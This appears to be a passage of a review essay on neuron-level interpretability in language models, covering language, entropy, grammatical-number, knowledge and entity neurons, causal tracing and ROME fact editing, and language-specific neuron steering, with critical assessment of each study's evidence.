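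For languages, they used proceedings of the European Parliament and found single neurons that were active on French text and almost inactive on other languages. Setting one such neuron to zero in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised the loss on French by 8% and hardly affected other languages. (Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a higher loss means worse prediction.) In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2%.

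Both kinds of evidence support the French neuron, but its causal effect is modest. Without it, even the smallest model keeps most of its ability to predict French, and the largest keeps nearly all of it. Researchers later looked for sets of neurons for each language.

It is also uncertain whether the neuron responds only to French, because it fires on French names in texts in other languages. Gurnee and colleagues point out that proving a neuron monosemantic would require deciding what counts as French and then searching billions of tokens for exceptions. Some of their other neurons looked less specific on closer inspection. Neurons found by probing for types of athlete responded to anything about a particular sport, and the hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada. Another neuron almost perfectly separated the titles of scientific papers from randomly chosen other text, but titles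 accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which are too rare to show up in a random sample.

### Compound words take several neurons

The results in the early layers were very different. A model has to recognise "social security" as a pair, because its meaning isn't just the meanings of its two tokens combined. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 such compounds, comparing each with pairs that shared only one of its words. Single neurons separated a compound from those pairs almost perfectly, so at first many neurons seemed to be dedicated to one compound.

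On a wider range of text, the same neurons fired for many unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". When the researchers measured its activation on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 passages that activated it most strongly contained German words beginning with "Schönhe", as in *Schönheit* ("beauty"). Anyone who looked only at those 20 passages might have concluded that the neuron detects German words related to beauty.

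The model can still recognise "social security" by combining neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that each respond to the phrase and to many other things, but those other things differ between the neurons. Adding up their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. This is sparse coding in Barlow's sense. It suits phrases well because only one two-word phrase can end at any token. The model never has to represent "social security" and "prime factors" at the same position, so the blends that caused trouble in Bowers's networks do not arise.

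However, a probe that needs several neurons doesn't prove such sharing. A model might represent living female footballers with three neurons, one that responds only to being alive, one only to being female and one only to football. A probe for the combination would fail at k = 1 and succeed at k = 3, as it does for "social security". The compound-word result is convincing because the researchers also checked what else each neuron responds to.

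### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

A model's weights start as random numbers, so a neuron might acquire its job by accident. A neuron that reflects something important about language should have a counterpart in a model trained from a different random start. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for such counterparts in five GPT2-medium models that differed only in their random starting weights.

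They ran all five copies on the same 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations most closely correlated with its own, and averaged the four correlations. Because some of the many candidates will correlate by chance, they repeated the search with random mixtures of the other copies' neurons and subtracted the result. They called a neuron universal if more than 0.5 remained, a threshold they admit is arbitrary.

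Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and higher, at 4.16%, in GPT2-small. Most of the universal neurons had a job that the researchers could describe:

- The most common type responds to one particular word or part of a word. A subtype responds to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it, and the models have such neurons for 18 of the 26 letters.
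- Some respond to the previous token, for example if it contains a comma, and others to the position in the text.
- Others respond to grammatical properties such as negation, or to subjects such as medicine, Canada or Japan.

The evidence for these neurons is mainly that they respond selectively, and many have near-duplicates in the same model. The researchers counted 105 neurons for the beginning-of-text marker. They suspect that some duplicates respond together only to common inputs, while each also responds to different rare ones. If so, a high correlation between two neurons would not show that either is monosemantic.

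Gurnee and colleagues took the low share as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. The test alone can't establish this, because a neuron could do one clear job in one model and have no counterpart in another. It does show that descriptions of individual neurons in one model mostly won't carry over to another, even one with the same design and training data.

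*Universal Neurons in GPT2* left open how much the models rely on these neurons as a group. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up with a nearly identical title, tracked five models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more numerous, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% of them were still universal at the next stage measured. Ablating them significantly raised the loss, and ablating those in the first layer affected the output most. This adds causal evidence that the models rely on these neurons as a group, but it doesn't confirm what any single neuron does.

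### Neurons that adjust confidence

A neuron can also have a clear job without representing a concept. While studying the universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues noticed one in the last layer of GPT2-medium with unusually large weights and almost no direct effect on the score of any word. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them probably does something useful.

The neuron works through layer normalisation, which rescales the final residual vector to a standard size before the model converts it into a score for each token. The neuron adds a long vector in a direction that has no direct effect on the scores. Normalisation then shrinks the whole vector more, including the parts that do affect the scores, so the scores move closer together. Suppose there are two candidate words with scores of 4 and 2, which correspond to probabilities of 88% and 12%. Halving both scores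 gives 73% and 27%, which keeps the ranking but makes the model less confident. Researchers call neurons like this entropy neurons, because entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by fixing the neuron at increasingly large values, which made the predictions less certain but left the ranking of the correct token mostly unchanged. They also found that a neuron with nearly the opposite output vector made the predictions more certain. As they acknowledged, forcing a neuron to an artificial value does not show that the model uses it that way on ordinary text.

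In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced the activations of six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small with their averages on ordinary web text, once letting the normalisation scale change in response and once holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two versions had about the same effect. For the entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with the scale held fixed, so most of their influence passes through normalisation. About a dozen of the 768 directions in the model's residual stream have almost no effect on the scores, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions, which seem to be reserved for them.

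Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several other model families, including LLaMA-2 7B. They also found neurons that shift predictions towards or away from the overall frequency of each word, which models fall back on when unsure. The evidence for both kinds of neuron is mainly causal. Someone looking for a common theme in the passages that activate an entropy neuron could easily miss its job, which is its effect on the output. Each model has several entropy neurons, so no single neuron sets the model's confidence.

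### Grammatical number in current transformers

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied the same problem as Lakretz and colleagues, but in transformers. They searched for features linked to singular and plural rather than for neurons. To find these features, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activations using a few features from a long learned list. Each feature is a direction that usually involves many neurons or residual-stream dimensions.

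Their main test was a form of activation patching. They took pairs such as "the dog in the park" and "the dogs in the park", gave a feature on the noun the value it has in the other sentence, and measured the model's preference for singular over plural across 367 verbs. A result of 0% means that the swap did nothing, and 100% that the model treated the sentence like its counterpart. These are the results for features in the embedding, the table that gives each token its first vector:

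| Model | Features found | Strongest feature, plural made singular | Strongest feature, singular made plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 plural | 63–74% | 19–26% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 3 plural | 47–110% | 25–37% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 3 plural, 1 singular | 33–88% | 67–96% |

The LSTM had one unit for singular and another for plural. These transformers mostly mark the plural and treat singular as the default, so removing a plural feature often makes the model produce "is" instead of "are". In Pythia-70M, several features mark the plural, and some specialise, one in people and another in concrete objects. The two larger models each have one dominant plural feature. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders split some single features into several, which would make plural marking look more spread out than it is.

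The distance between subject and verb matters in Pythia-70M, as it did in the LSTM. One feature promotes plural verbs only when other words separate the subject from the verb. The model copies this feature onto every token of the clause in between, where it can interfere with that clause's own verb. In "the lawyers that the minister…", the next verb should agree with "minister", but the plural feature from "lawyers" promotes a plural verb. Removing the feature there made the model favour singular verbs more strongly.

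Solinsky and Pakhomov checked another feature in unaltered sentences such as "the man that the dog sees". Its value followed the number of the second noun, "dog", and the model did not use it to make the verb agree with the main subject, "man". Yet forcing the feature on at the end of such sentences strongly promoted plural verbs, so by the standard that Radford and colleagues applied to the sentiment neuron, it would have counted as a cause of agreement with the main subject.

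## Knowledge neurons

Almost every sentence involves grammatical number, which has only two values, whereas a fact such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland comes up rarely and concerns one particular thing. That makes the fact more like the grandmother in the idea of a grandmother cell. A language model can state a great many such facts, and most researchers have looked for them in the feed-forward blocks, which hold about two-thirds of the model's parameters.

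### Feed-forward blocks as keys and values

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) compares the block to a lookup table. It calls a neuron's input column kᵢ a key, which determines when an entry applies, and its output vector vᵢ a value, which the block retrieves. Unlike an ordinary lookup table, the block retrieves many entries at once and adds them up with different weights.

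They tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer and found the 25 passages that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 passages and found at least one for every neuron. In the first nine layers, most patterns concerned wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes". Patterns of meaning were more common in the later layers, where one neuron responded to text about television shows.

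To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues converted each vᵢ into word scores, as the model does with its final residual vector, and took the highest-scoring word as the one the neuron promotes. One neuron in layer 15 promotes "part", and 92% of the 50 passages that activate it most continue with "part", as in "owing in large part". But across all neurons, the promoted word matched the actual next word of the most activating passage in at most 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance, and almost never in the first ten layers.

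These findings don't show that each fact has its own neuron. The students found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average, although some of these were related. For example, one neuron responded to passages ending in "press" and to passages about the news. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of passages, the word that the whole block promoted most was not the top word of any of its neurons. When a neuron's top word did match the block's, it was usually a common word like "the" or "of".

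### The search for a fact's neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed that a few neurons express each fact. They gave BERT-base sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and recorded the probability it assigned to the right answer. They then scored each of the model's 36,864 neurons by how much its activation at the blank contributed to that probability.

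A simple score would be the gradient, which is how fast P changes when one nudges the neuron's activation. But if the neuron has already pushed P close to its maximum, a further nudge does almost nothing, and an important neuron gets a score near zero. Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients, which add up the gradient on the whole way from zero to the neuron's normal activation ā:

score = ā × ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα

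Here P′(x) is the gradient when the neuron's activation is x, and α runs from 0 to 1. They approximated the integral with 20 equal steps:

score ≈ (ā/20) × [P′(ā/20) + P′(2ā/20) + … + P′(ā)]

If only this one neuron changes, the integral equals P(ā) − P(0), the drop in probability from setting the neuron to zero. Calculating the integral separately for every neuron would take over 700,000 gradients per prompt. Dai and colleagues report 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, so they presumably scaled many neurons at once. In that case, a neuron's score also depends on the other neurons' activations and can differ from the effect of ablating that neuron alone.

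They then narrowed the list by keeping, for each prompt, only the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score. Some of these might respond to the wording rather than the fact, so they repeated the search with differently worded prompts, about nine per fact, and kept the neurons that passed in more than a threshold share of them, initially 70%. For each relation, such as "capital of" or "place of birth", they raised or lowered this threshold by five percentage points at a time until facts had between two and five neurons on average.

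The small number of neurons per fact is therefore partly built into the method. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that if the share stays at 70%, the average number of neurons remaining per fact in BERT ranges from 0.2 for one relation to 29 for another. To get an average of two to five for every relation, they had to vary the share from about 52% to 96%.

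### What the neurons do in BERT

Dai and colleagues ran the search on 27,738 facts from 34 relations. For comparison, they selected neurons by activation alone and applied the same filters.

| | Integrated gradients | Activation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
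| Change in the right answer's probability with the neurons at zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change with their activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The changes in probability are relative, so a fall of 29% takes an answer from, say, 60% to about 43%, and BERT would often still give that answer. The comparison with the baseline is also less impressive than it looks, because integrated gradients select neurons for their effect on the probability of the answer, and the test then measures the same effect. The baseline selects neurons without using that effect. Still, it is notable that about four neurons out of 36,864 have such a large effect.

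The overlaps suggest that the neurons are only partly specific to one fact. Each fact has about four neurons, and two facts about capitals share more than one on average. A shared neuron may have more to do with capitals in general than with Dublin.

Dai and colleagues also ran a more independent test on text from the web. They collected passages that contained both names in a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and blanked out the second. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these passages, compared with 0.019 on passages that contained only the first name. The Dublin neurons activated most on passages that described Dublin as the capital of Ireland. They activated much less on one that called Dublin an iconic destination, so the two names together aren't enough to activate them strongly. But the neurons might be responding to the word "capital", and ruling that out would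 require passages about the capitals of other countries.

The researchers also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the output vectors of the fact's neurons and adding eight times the new answer's word vector. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they edited random neurons instead. This shows that the neurons are active when a prompt calls for the fact and that their output affects the prediction, but not that they stored the old answer, because the researchers wrote the new one in directly.

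Erasing whole relations worked unevenly. For each of four relations, Dai and colleagues set the output vectors of the 20 most frequent knowledge neurons to zero. Erasing the place-of-birth neurons raised perplexity on that relation from 1,450 to 2,996, and on other relations by only 1.1%. But BERT had little knowledge of birthplaces to erase, since a perplexity of 1,450 means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,450 equally likely words. BERT predicted citizenship best of the four relations, and erasing the citizenship neurons raised perplexity on that relation only from 28.0 to 38.3.

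### Two neurons for singular and plural determiners

Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar. In "Carl cures those horses", BERT has to choose "those" over "that" because "horses" is plural. The search found one neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". It found the plural neuron for every noun they paired with a plural determiner and never for a noun with a singular one. Setting the plural neuron to zero also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although those words were not used in the search. The singular neuron had a similar but weaker effect.

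BERT therefore seems to have number neurons much like those Lakretz and colleagues found in an LSTM. Niu and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that the method finds knowledge, though it could also be counted as a success for the method. With the neurons set to zero, BERT still preferred the right determiner in 94.8% of sentences, down from 100%. That was the largest drop in four sets of sentences, and the drops in the other three were between 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which usually goes with a plural noun but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons hold "token expression patterns", statistical habits about which words occur together, rather than knowledge of grammar or facts.

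If BERT can choose the right determiner without the plural neuron, that neuron can't be the only place where BERT represents plurals, though it could still be one of several. The result for "scattered" is weaker evidence. A model that predicts words should give "scattered" a higher probability before a plural noun, so a neuron that represented only plurality could have the same effect.

Their results do undermine one argument for knowledge neurons. Dai and colleagues had found most of their neurons in BERT's last few layers and linked this to earlier evidence that later layers handle meaning, but Niu and colleagues found the grammar neurons in the same layers. The search scores a neuron by its influence on the probability of a word, so it will find neurons for whatever makes that word likely, whether a fact, a grammatical rule or a common phrase, and someone then has to decide what each neuron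 represents. The search also found a third neuron for about nine in ten pairs with "this" or "that". Niu and colleagues left it out because it sometimes appeared with "these" too and did not separate singular from plural well.

### Causal tracing and ROME

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for facts in whole feed-forward blocks rather than single neurons. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs. In the first, GPT-2 XL is given "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so the model can no longer identify the subject. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal state to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried information needed for the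 prediction.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve stored information about the subject once the model has processed the whole name, and that attention heads in later layers then copy the relevant part to the position where the model predicts the answer.

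To test this, they wrote new facts into one block with a method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on short texts that end with the subject, and average the activations of all the block's neurons at the subject's last token. This list of activations, k\*, is the key.
2. Search for an output vector, v\*, that makes the model give the new answer, such as Paris for the Space Needle, while changing its predictions after "Space Needle is a" as little as possible.
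3. Change the block's second table of weights so that k\* produces v\*.

If W is that table, arranged so that Wk is the block's output for activations k, the new table is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C describes which activations tend to occur together in ordinary text, and using its inverse reduces the edit's effect on other facts. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*.

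The formula changes the output vectors of many neurons at once. Suppose a block has three neurons, C has no effect, and k\* is (3, 1, 0). If the block's output must change by r, the first neuron's output vector changes by 0.3r, the second's by 0.1r and the third's not at all. When the model processes the subject, the changes add up to 3 × 0.3r + 1 × 0.1r = r. No single neuron contains the new fact, so even a perfect ROME edit would not be evidence for dedicated neurons.

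Meng and colleagues compared editing methods by using them to insert false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". In the first two columns of the table below, an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more likely than the true one. The last column gives the share of similar subjects, such as other physicists, for which the true answer remains more likely.

| GPT-2 XL | Original wording | Other wordings | Similar subjects unharmed |
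|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge-neuron edit | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Changing the knowledge neurons hardly worked, though Dai and colleagues had developed that method for BERT. After the ROME edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Pierre Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, and it still treated the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer.

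### Reversed and reworded facts

Someone who learns a new fact can usually rephrase it and draw conclusions from it. Niu and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B can do this after a ROME edit. In one test, they edited the models to give, for example, Rome as the capital of Canada, and then had them complete "Rome is the capital of". In another, they changed the philosopher Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics and checked whether the models now completed "Anaxagoras is a" with "linguist" rather than "philosopher".

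The edit succeeded on the original wording in at least 96% of cases. It carried over to the reversed statement in only 24% to 34% of cases, depending on the model and relation, and to the name of the occupation in 52% to 58%. In one example, Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

The reversal test is harder to pass than it sounds, because an edit counts as successful only if the model now prefers Canada to Italy after "Rome is the capital of". Someone who had just learned that Canada's capital was Rome might still say "Italy", since nothing about Italy has changed. Meng and colleagues had also said that their edits work in one direction, because the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the reversed sentence. The occupation test does not have this problem. Working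 in linguistics and being a linguist are nearly the same thing, yet almost half of the edits failed to carry over. ROME seems to change the model's output after certain combinations of words more reliably than it changes a fact about a person.

Niu and colleagues also questioned the two-stage account of recall. When they applied causal tracing to grammatical agreement, they did not see separate stages, with feed-forward blocks acting early and attention acting late. For facts, the two stages appeared on average but were absent in many individual cases.

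### Locating a fact and editing it

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing the model there should work best. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. For many of these facts, tracing pointed to layers well outside the range researchers normally edit. Hase and colleagues applied ROME at different layers and checked whether it worked better for a fact at the layers where tracing had found a stronger effect.

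In most layers, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was close to zero, and in layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, it was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME succeeded so often that little variation was left to explain. Its average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. But they got similar results with other editing methods and with other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when they made the editing task resemble tracing, by adding the same noise to the subject and training the model to give the right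 answer anyway.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. Every block adds to the same residual stream. Suppose several early blocks together add 4 to the score for "Seattle". An edit to a later block that adds 10 to the score for "Paris" changes the answer and leaves the early blocks unchanged. On this account, many layers could hold a fact, but only some of them do. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they note one difficulty, which is that later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones.

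Causal tracing may still be right about where information flows, but the result weakens a common argument in this field, that if editing the components found by a search changes the model's behaviour, the search must have been right. Hase and colleagues name Dai and colleagues among the researchers who argued this way. A successful edit at one location supports that conclusion only if the same edit works less well elsewhere. The comparison with random neurons in BERT was a step towards such a test, but random neurons are a weak baseline.

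### Facts and entities in newer work

The original attribution method is still in use. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, a 2026 paper, uses it to find neurons linked to knowledge about social bias and then strengthens them. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) question the method's assumption that a fact has a fixed location and propose "query localization" instead.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that the highest-scoring neurons do not store facts. The study repeated the search on 20 factual prompts in the last layer of GPT-2 small and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. Eight neurons came up in at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Four of the eight are also in Niu and colleagues' lists for GPT-2, three for masculine pronouns and one for singular verbs. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the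 right answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average. According to *Darkness Visible*, these neurons push the prediction towards function words such as "the", and removing them leaves more probability for an answer that attention has already supplied.

This is a serious problem for the scoring method, because a filter that keeps neurons common to many wordings of a fact would also keep neurons common to all prompts. But this problem does not fully explain the results in BERT, where facts with different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average, and zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the answer. The experiment also covered only one layer, where the model may already have retrieved the fact.

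Some later evidence supports the view that single neurons are worth interpreting. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary neurons with the features that sparse autoencoders learn, in models including Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. In a test of how well a few units reveal a property of the text, neurons scored 0.827 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.876 in Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.846 and 0.879 for the autoencoder features. However, neurons in versions of these models with random weights scored 0.798 and 0.837. Most of the score therefore doesn't depend on anything the model has learned, and the test provides little evidence about whether neurons hold facts.

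The best reply to the critics is *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), which looks for neurons that represent a person or thing rather than a fact about it. The study ran models on many prompts about the same entity and selected the neurons that responded consistently. It found candidate "entity cells" in the early layers of seven models from five families. Suppressing an entity's cells specifically impaired the model's recall of facts about that entity, and activating a single cell was often enough to make the model recall facts consistent with the entity.

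This is close to what Lettvin's surgeon did to Portnoy, and it avoids several objections to knowledge neurons. A neuron that only promotes a particular answer, or a function word, would not affect many different facts about one person. The amnesia is also evidence that the neurons are necessary, which a successful edit cannot provide. But the claim is limited to "a substantial subset of entities", and the study describes the neurons as points of access to knowledge rather than the place where the model stores it. Such neurons could exist alongside the late neurons in *Darkness Visible*. Early neurons would identify the subject, later components would retrieve what the model knows about it, and the last layer would adjust the choice of word.

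Researchers still dispute how many components take part in the retrieval itself. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) takes the opposing view. If retrieval is redundant, suppressing a few of the neurons that carry a fact will often leave the answer unchanged, as Niu and colleagues found with the determiner neurons. An entity cell can still be necessary if everything the model retrieves later depends on first recognising whom the text is about.

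## Language neurons

Languages should be easier to find inside a model than facts. A given fact comes up rarely, but every sentence of a French text is an example of French, so researchers can collect millions of examples. The single French neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found hardly mattered in their largest model, so later researchers looked for a set of neurons for each language.

Answering a question in French requires both understanding and writing French, and these abilities may depend on different neurons. A score for the quality of a French answer reflects both. Multiple-choice questions mostly test understanding, because the model only has to pick an option, while checking which language the output is in tests only writing. Researchers disagree about language neurons partly because they use different tests.

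### The entropy method

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the search that most later studies use or try to improve. They ran LLaMA-2 on Wikipedia text in seven languages (English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese), with 100 million tokens for each. For every neuron, they measured the share of tokens in each language on which its activation was above zero. They divided each share by the sum of all seven, which gives seven fractions q₁ to q₇ that add up to one, and calculated the entropy of those fractions:

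score = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + q₇ ln q₇)

They called this score language activation probability entropy. It is unrelated to the entropy neurons that regulate a model's confidence. A low score means the neuron's activity is concentrated in one or two languages. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens and on 5% of tokens in each of the other six languages. These rates add up to 90%, so French accounts for 0.667 of the total and each of the others for 0.056. French contributes 0.27 to the score and the other six together contribute 0.96, for a total of 1.23. A neuron equally active in all seven languages scores ln 7, or 1.95, the maximum.

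The score ignores how active a neuron is overall. A neuron that is active on only 6% of French tokens and 0.5% of the others scores 1.23, the same as the neuron active on 60% of French tokens. Tang and colleagues therefore count a neuron for a language only if its share of active tokens there exceeds the 95th percentile of all such shares. In LLaMA-2 70B this threshold is 51.5%, which keeps the neuron at 60% and excludes the one at 6%.

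The method selects the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores instead of using a fixed cutoff. It will therefore return about 23,000 of LLaMA-2 70B's 2.29 million neurons however the model handles languages, so the size of the set is not a finding. Membership also depends on which languages are compared. A neuron active on 60% of French and Spanish tokens and 5% of tokens in each of the other languages scores 1.31, but it would look purely French if Spanish were left out.

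### What LLaMA-2 70B loses

Tang and colleagues assigned 836 neurons in LLaMA-2 70B to English and between 4,980 and 6,154 to each of the other six languages. They suggest that English needs fewer because the model was trained mostly on English. The seven counts add up to about 34,500, so each neuron in the set is assigned to 1.5 languages on average.

Most language neurons are near the two ends of the model. The second of its 80 layers has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each, and each of the last four has over 1,000. The model's representations of a sentence and its translations are also most similar in the middle layers. Tang and colleagues concluded that the early layers convert each language into a shared representation and that the last layers convert the result back into words of a particular language. On this account, the early language neurons help the model understand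 text and the late ones help it produce text.

To test what the neurons do, they set each language's neurons to zero and had the model answer general questions translated into six languages. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. These are the results for four of the languages:

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers | Vietnamese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 |
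| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.14 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 |

Removing a language's neurons harms performance far more than removing random ones, but it also harms other languages. Removing the French neurons lowers the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29, and removing the Spanish neurons lowers the French score almost as much as removing the French neurons does. That might be because French and Spanish are related, but Spanish and Vietnamese have little in common except the Latin alphabet, and removing the Vietnamese neurons lowers Spanish by 1.02 points and Vietnamese by only 0.96. The neurons look more selective when the test is perplexity. In LLaMA-2 7B, zeroing one language's neurons raised perplexity mostly on that language.

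The ratings don't separate understanding from production, but one example suggests that production is impaired more. With its Chinese neurons set to zero, the model was asked in simplified Chinese to describe the view from the top of Mount Everest. It replied in a jumble of traditional Chinese characters and English, but it had evidently understood the question, because it wrote as a climber excited to have reached the summit.

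### Steering the output language

If the neurons control production, turning them on should make a model write in their language. LLaMA-2 70B often answers non-English questions in English. Tang and colleagues raised each language's neurons to their average activation on text in that language. The share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian, from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese and from 73% to 90% for French. The quality ratings changed much less, and the rating for Vietnamese fell slightly. When they turned off the Spanish neurons and turned on the Chinese ones, the model answered a Spanish question about time management in fluent Chinese, except for the first word, which was the English "Time".

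Later work supports this on more languages. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) translated six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", into 21 languages and tried to make Llama-3.1-8B answer each one in each of the other languages. They set the neurons for the question's language to zero or a small negative number, and added the average activation of the target language's neurons to those neurons' existing activations. With the lowest-scoring 5% of neurons, this worked in 55.4% of cases, compared with 42.8% when they replaced the activations, as Tang and colleagues had done. It was easier to force the model to answer in common languages than in rare ones.

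They also switched off the neurons for one major language after another while asking questions in English. Without its English neurons, the model sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian. Without its English and French neurons, it switched mainly to Russian, and after further removals it switched to Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. Some answers stayed in English throughout, so the English neurons that this method finds can't be the only thing that keeps a model writing in English.

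Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, report over 90% success on average, but by a much easier standard. They gave the model an unfinished sentence in one language and compared the probabilities of the missing answer in that language and in the target language. An intervention succeeded if it made the target-language answer any more likely relative to the original one, even if the model would still have given the original answer.

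All of these interventions change hundreds or thousands of neurons at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also reports many language-specific neurons but none that controls the output language by itself. It suggests that these neurons may handle narrower tasks, such as producing one part of speech in one language. For example, an automatic description of one neuron mentions Arabic grammatical forms in religious or formal text.

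The location of the neurons in newer models also suggests that they help produce language. Gurgurov and colleagues found them mostly in layers 17 to 28 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, with few in the early layers, and *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) found them mainly in the final layers of models trained to follow instructions. If a model converts a language into a shared representation in its early layers, the entropy method finds few of the neurons that do this in these newer models.

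### Tests of understanding

Language models usually do worse in languages that are rare in their training data. If language neurons held a model's ability to understand Hindi or Urdu, strengthening them might help. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. They trained each model on a task in English and tested it on the same task in another language, while holding that language's neurons at a chosen value, such as their average on Wikipedia text.

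In one task, XNLI, the model judges whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. No setting improved accuracy by more than 0.6 percentage points, and many lowered it. In the other task, XQuAD, the model answers a question about a passage. A few settings helped in one language, but none helped consistently. Training only the language neurons on the English task did not help either, and training random neurons gave similar results.

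Mondal and colleagues think the interventions failed because the neurons also carry information about the task, which the new values overwrite. That is plausible, but the experiment does not show that the neurons are polysemantic. A neuron with a single function can also carry information in how its activation varies from word to word, and holding it constant erases that variation. When a model is reading Hindi, its Hindi neurons are presumably already active, so setting them to their Hindi average may help little.

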